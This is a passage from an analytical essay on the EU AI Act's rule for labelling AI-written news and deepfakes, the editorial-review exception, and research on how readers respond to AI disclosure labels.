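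Helberger contrasted the AI Act with the Council of Europe's AI Convention. She thought the convention's duty to protect fair access to public debate could also justify measures that encourage diversity in recommenders or give parties equal opportunities online. Unlike the Act, the convention has no fixed list of high-risk uses. States must judge the context, severity and probability of harm case by case and, where appropriate, consider the views of the people affected. They could therefore examine a news recommender without first adding it to an annex.

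The convention and the AI Act differ in degree. Helberger, de Vreese and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI and Democracy*, a study for the Council of Europe, acknowledged that both are risk-based. In their view, the convention differs by adding duties to promote equality, individual autonomy and innovation in the public interest. The AI Act grew out of product law and has to balance rights against the internal market and innovation. They thought this made its protection of rights vulnerable to economic and geopolitical pressure.

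The study also weakens the case for putting deepfakes at the centre of the debate. Helberger and colleagues argued that generative AI's main challenge to democracy is probably the mass of low-quality, polarising and discriminatory content it enables, along with technology companies' growing power over content and infrastructure. Listing deepfakes as high-risk would not address most of this. Their central finding was that safe technology is not enough, because its effects also depend on the institutions that use it and on who controls the infrastructure.

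For now, the Council of Europe's AI convention offers a newspaper's readers little direct protection. It opened for signature in September 2024, with the EU among the first signatories, but it binds only the parties that ratify it. Even then, it applies directly only to public authorities, and each state decides how to address the risks from private companies. Its terms are so general that two governments could apply it to the same recommender and reach opposite results. The Council has begun to add detail through HUDERIA, a method for assessing risks to human rights and democracy, and a December 2025 guidance note on generative AI and freedom of expression. Helberger and colleagues' first recommendation in June 2026 was nonetheless for more substantive guidance.

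## When must readers be told that AI wrote the news?

Article 50(4) of the AI Act is more concrete than the convention. Since 2 August 2026 it has required the regional newspaper to tell its readers when it publishes deepfakes or certain AI-generated text on matters of public interest. Text doesn't need a label if an editor checks the article and someone takes responsibility for it. Helberger and the Commission disagree about how much the editor has to do.

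### Which texts need a label?

The rule covers text that an AI system has generated or manipulated. In a 2024 paper, Piasecki, Helberger and colleagues wanted this to include any news article in which AI wrote part of the substance, even if a journalist then paraphrased it. They would not include articles for which AI was used only for research.

The labelling rule also requires that the text be published to inform the public. The European Commission counts a text as published if a fairly large and open-ended group of people can read it, even behind a paywall. A news summary that a chatbot shows only to the person who asked for it doesn't count, so the newspaper's chatbot doesn't need this label on its individual answers. Readers must still be told that they are dealing with AI.

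Finally, the text must concern a matter of public interest. The Commission reads this broadly to include local politics, public services, the courts, health, consumer safety and any cultural or economic development that may merit public debate. It gives the example of a lifestyle website comparing diets for a disease. A match report probably needs no label, since sport is not on the list, but a report on what a new stadium will cost the town probably does. Piasecki and colleagues had warned that sorting articles by topic would create extra work for newsrooms, and suggested labelling all AI-generated news instead.

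The date of publication matters more than the date of writing. An article that AI wrote in July 2026 needs a label if the newspaper published it in August, but the newspaper doesn't have to label its older archive. Readers must see the notice when they first encounter the text, so a line in the terms of use is not enough.

### When does an editor's approval replace the label?

The editorial exception has two conditions. The text must have gone through human review or editorial control, and a person or company must hold editorial responsibility for publishing it.

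Piasecki and colleagues feared that a broad reading of the exemption would leave very little of the rule, because media organisations exercise some editorial control over nearly everything they publish. They proposed exempting only text that a journalist had "sufficiently transformed". Paraphrasing would not be enough, nor would fact-checking, which leaves the AI as the author. They argued that readers trust some journalists more than others and should be able to choose between human and AI authors in the same way.

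The European Commission chose a different test in its July 2026 guidelines. Either someone with relevant knowledge must examine the substance of the text, and at least check the facts, or a responsible editor must exercise real control, with the authority to approve, change or reject the text on substantive grounds. A spell-check, a quick glance, an automated review or the mere existence of an editorial policy does not qualify. If AI changes the substance after an editor has signed off, the exception no longer applies.

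The two tests give different results only when an editor checks AI text without rewriting it:

| Case | If a journalist must transform the text | If a substantive review is enough |
|---|---|---|
| AI summary of a story about the town council, published unreviewed | Label | Label |
| The same summary, approved by an editor | Label, unless the editor substantially rewrote it | No label if the editor checked the facts; label if the approval was cursory |
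| Approved article that AI later reworks | Label if AI wrote part of the new version's substance | Label if AI changed the substance |

The first case is one of the Commission's examples. Even if a journalist wrote the full story and an editor approved it, the summary is a new text that nobody has checked. The third case could arise if the newspaper used a tool to rewrite finished articles for its app. Piasecki and colleagues did not discuss this case, but its result follows from their general argument. An editor could presumably restore the exception by checking the new version.

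The wording of the Act supports the Commission's reading. It refers to a "process of human review or editorial control", which describes checking a text without specifying how much of it must change. The stricter reading would also make the exception superfluous. Piasecki and colleagues argued that a sufficiently transformed text would no longer count as AI-generated, but then the duty would not apply in the first place.

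The Commission's test lets media companies rely on their existing editorial procedures, but it is vague about what happens when those procedures are weak. Suppose an editor at the newspaper approves 40 AI summaries an hour. This may follow house procedure, but 90 seconds per text leaves little time to check facts, so a regulator could reasonably call the approval cursory.

A smaller uncertainty is whether news outlets must name whoever holds editorial responsibility. The Commission says that this party's identity and contact details should be easy to find, for instance in a website's legal information. The Media and Journalism Research Center (MJRC), which is studying how newsrooms apply the rule, concluded in *Who has to say it was AI?* that the law does not appear to require this. Most newspapers name a publisher or editor anyway.

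### Deepfakes have no editorial exception

The exception covers only text. A newsroom must still disclose deepfake images, audio and video, even if an editor has checked them. The European Commission gives the example of a newspaper podcast in which AI clones the voices of the regular presenters and a guest discussing the news. If the regional newspaper used a presenter's cloned voice to read an AI-written script that an editor had checked, the recording would probably need a label, but the script would not need one on the website.

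AI-generated or AI-altered content counts as a deepfake if it resembles something that exists or plausibly could, and would falsely appear authentic to part of the expected audience, including children or older people. This applies even if the newspaper does not intend to deceive anyone. Colour correction and noise removal normally do not turn a news photograph into a deepfake, but substantial AI changes to its background can if they go beyond standard editorial practice.

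Satire and art are subject to a lighter disclosure rule, under which the disclosure must not spoil the work. This rule applies only if the work is evidently satirical or artistic, and the Commission excludes news reporting from it. A deepfake that both informs and entertains is treated as informative and needs the normal label.

The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-generated Content* (2026) sets out the details of labelling. It is voluntary; independent experts drafted it and the Commission published it on 10 June. Companies that sign it must use a visible label built around the letters "AI", such as the free EU icon. On a text, the label can go near the headline. A deepfake video needs it at the start and again after interruptions such as advertising breaks, and an audio deepfake normally opens with a short spoken notice.

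Piasecki and colleagues found the deepfake rule easier to justify than the text rule. A deepfake label warns people that something which looks real is not, while a text label tells them how the text was made but not whether the events it describes took place.

### Does the rule change anything for the press?

AlgoSoc reported that, at the April 2024 panel on the Act, Helberger expected the transparency duties would most likely not apply to editorial content. Her forecast was correct for carefully edited text, because a newspaper does not have to label AI drafts that it has properly checked.

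The text rule still covers AI summaries, translations and short reports that go online without a check, so it is not purely symbolic. These uses of AI are attractive because they save an editor's time, but the newspaper now has to spend some of that time on review or label the text. The rule may therefore change how newsrooms work more than what their readers see.

The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, it is whichever is lower, so a regional publisher in that group with a turnover of €20 million could be fined up to €600,000.

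Proving a violation is harder. As the MJRC notes, an article without a label may have been written by a human, fall outside the rule or fall within the exception. Readers cannot tell these cases apart, and the MJRC considers software that detects AI text unreliable. The newspaper's internal records may not help much either. Under the Code, signatories without existing editorial procedures must write down who is responsible and how they organise reviews, but they need not document the review of each text. Media companies can rely on the procedures they already have. A regulator that suspects a newspaper of approving summaries without reading them may therefore need someone inside the newsroom to confirm it.

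### What Dutch readers said

Piasecki and colleagues based their criticism of the exception partly on an experiment with Dutch news readers. They recruited 227 people from a larger survey of 1,448, although their statistical tests appear to cover only 207. Each participant saw one headline on a generic news page, about either a private donation to the national museum or rising immigration. The researchers treated the first topic as neutral and the second as politicised. A label attributed the article to either a human journalist or AI.

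Across all four versions, 60.3% of participants agreed that they would feel manipulated if nobody told them that AI, rather than a human journalist, had written their news, while 21.5% disagreed. The label made no significant difference to whether people would share the article or pay for it, but with only about 50 people per version, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect.

In a footnote and an appendix, the researchers reported that people who saw the immigration headline with the AI label trusted both the source and the information less than those who saw it with the human label. There was no such difference for the museum headline. The immigration result fits poorly with the article's main discussion, which suggests that disclosing AI use has no direct effect on how trustworthy people find the content. But the result is fragile, because the researchers ran 17 tests of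 this kind and would expect about one to look significant by chance.

The manipulation question is the bigger problem when judging the editorial exception, because it did not mention editorial review. The phrase "instead of a human journalist" may even have suggested that no human was involved. Someone who agreed with it might still be content with an AI summary that an editor had checked. Piasecki and colleagues nevertheless concluded that the exception goes against the audience's interests. In their November 2025 submission to the AI Office, Helberger and colleagues repeated that readers want to know about AI authorship regardless of editorial control. They also cited BBC research on labels, but did not describe its findings.

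The experiment suggests that readers generally want to know when AI wrote an article, but not whether they still want to know once they learn that an editor has checked the text. Researchers could test this directly by showing two groups the same AI-written article, one with a note about an editor's review and one without, and asking each group whether it wanted a label.

### What is the label for?

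The case for the exception depends on the purpose of the label. If readers have a moral right to know who or what wrote their news, an editor's check is irrelevant. If the aim is to protect them from unchecked falsehoods, an editor who verifies the text and a publisher who takes responsibility for it are a reasonable substitute for the label.

Piasecki and colleagues complained in 2024 that the objective of the text rule was unclear, and it remains unclear under the Code. The Code presents the label as information about a text's artificial origin, not its trustworthiness. Yet a text no longer needs the label after an editorial check, which makes the text more trustworthy without changing its origin.

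In their submission, Helberger and colleagues asked the AI Office to decide on the goal first, because each goal calls for a different kind of disclosure:

- To flag synthetic content, a clear and standardised label could be enough, provided people notice it. Research shows that they often overlook labels.
- To help readers judge an article, a newspaper should explain what AI did, what data it used and what the newsroom did to make the result reliable. The explanation should be fuller for an AI-written article than for a spell-check.
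- To empower readers, the newspaper should let them filter out AI-written news, report an article, point out bias and complain.

The evidence for the third option is mixed. In the 2024 experiment, 38.1% wanted to be able to complain to the news organisation, but only 24.3% wanted to be able to talk to the editor. The average score for filtering was 3.85 on a scale from 1 to 7, slightly below the midpoint of 4. Piasecki and colleagues called it moderately high because they took the midpoint to be 3. Many readers would like more control, but these numbers do not show that most would.

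### The costs of labelling

A short label can mislead readers about how much of the work AI did. In a 2023 experiment by Sacha Altay and Fabrizio Gilardi, which Piasecki and colleagues discussed, people were less willing to share headlines labelled as AI-generated. The submission attributes this kind of scepticism to readers' assumption that AI did everything without human supervision. If the regional newspaper put only an "AI" label on a summary its editor had checked, some readers would probably make the same mistake. This is an argument for the editorial exception, or for a label that mentions the editor.

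Longer explanations also have drawbacks. Helberger and colleagues described a then unpublished experiment with three kinds of disclosure, in which a two-sentence notice produced the most trust and a five-sentence one produced less. They recommended layered disclosure, in which readers first see a short notice and can then open the details. But a notice that makes people trust a poor article has failed, so researchers should also measure whether readers understand what AI did and judge the article more accurately.

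According to the submission, recent research suggests that labels on deepfakes make people more aware of deepfakes in general, but also less inclined to share good-quality, authentic news. Practical tips on recognising synthetic content helped people detect it, apparently without making them more sceptical of the news media. Labels on AI-generated political satire helped viewers understand and enjoy the joke. These findings come from different formats, so they give the newspaper little guidance on labelling a council story.

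The final Code adopted only part of what Helberger and colleagues wanted. Its icons distinguish "generated" from "modified" content, and in user tests in several member states, a clear text label such as "modified" made the icon easier to notice and understand. Signatories may add a second layer explaining what AI changed. The Code encourages them to let outsiders report missing or incorrect labels, and requires them to review substantiated reports. It has no provision for letting readers filter out AI-written news.

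A stricter code would have faced Stenbom's objection about regulating journalism. That objection is weak against a small icon on a text that nobody checked, but stronger against the "sufficiently transformed" test, because a regulator would have to compare an AI draft with the published article and decide whether the journalist had changed enough. Under the Commission's test, a regulator might also ask what an editor did, but the newsroom decides how much to rewrite.

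Piasecki and colleagues, like Stenbom, wanted publishers to do more than the law demands. They advised news organisations to disclose AI-generated content even where the Act exempts them, because readers who find out later may feel manipulated. The regional newspaper could do this with two sentences under a summary, saying that AI wrote the summary and an editor checked it against the original article.

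### What newsrooms have done since August 2026

There is little early evidence on newsroom practice. In September 2026 the European Commission (2026) listed 192 signatories of the Code's section on labelling. They included the Lithuanian news sites 15min, Delfi, Lrytas and Bernardinai.lt and the Greek media group Alter Ego Media. Axel Springer, which publishes *Bild*, and DPG Media, which runs NU.nl, were not on the list.

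A publisher that is not on the list may still be complying with the law. Signing makes it easier to demonstrate compliance. Companies that don't sign have to show that their own methods are adequate, and the European Commission warns in its guidance that different national authorities will assess these methods individually. But a newspaper that reviews all its AI text and publishes no deepfakes has nothing to label, so it gains little from signing.

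The change may be greater for small newsrooms that have never written down how they work. In Journalism Funders Forum's *Transparency as an Obligation* (2026), the media researcher Krisztina Rozgonyi said that regular professional editing should satisfy the exception, but that each person's responsibilities must be clear. She expected some smaller outlets to have to write down their editorial policies for the first time. She also thought improving audiences' AI literacy deserved more attention.

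The MJRC's study should provide better evidence. Its researchers began with a small group of outlets in Hungary, Romania and Germany. They planned a first report for November 2026, followed by a wider audit, a newsroom survey and interviews through 2027. According to MJRC's *AI Transparency Project Description* (2026), the study's main contribution will be to compare what audiences can see with what newsrooms describe. The researchers will not try to detect AI text or judge whether an outlet complies, so even the full study cannot show how often editors approve AI summaries without reading them.
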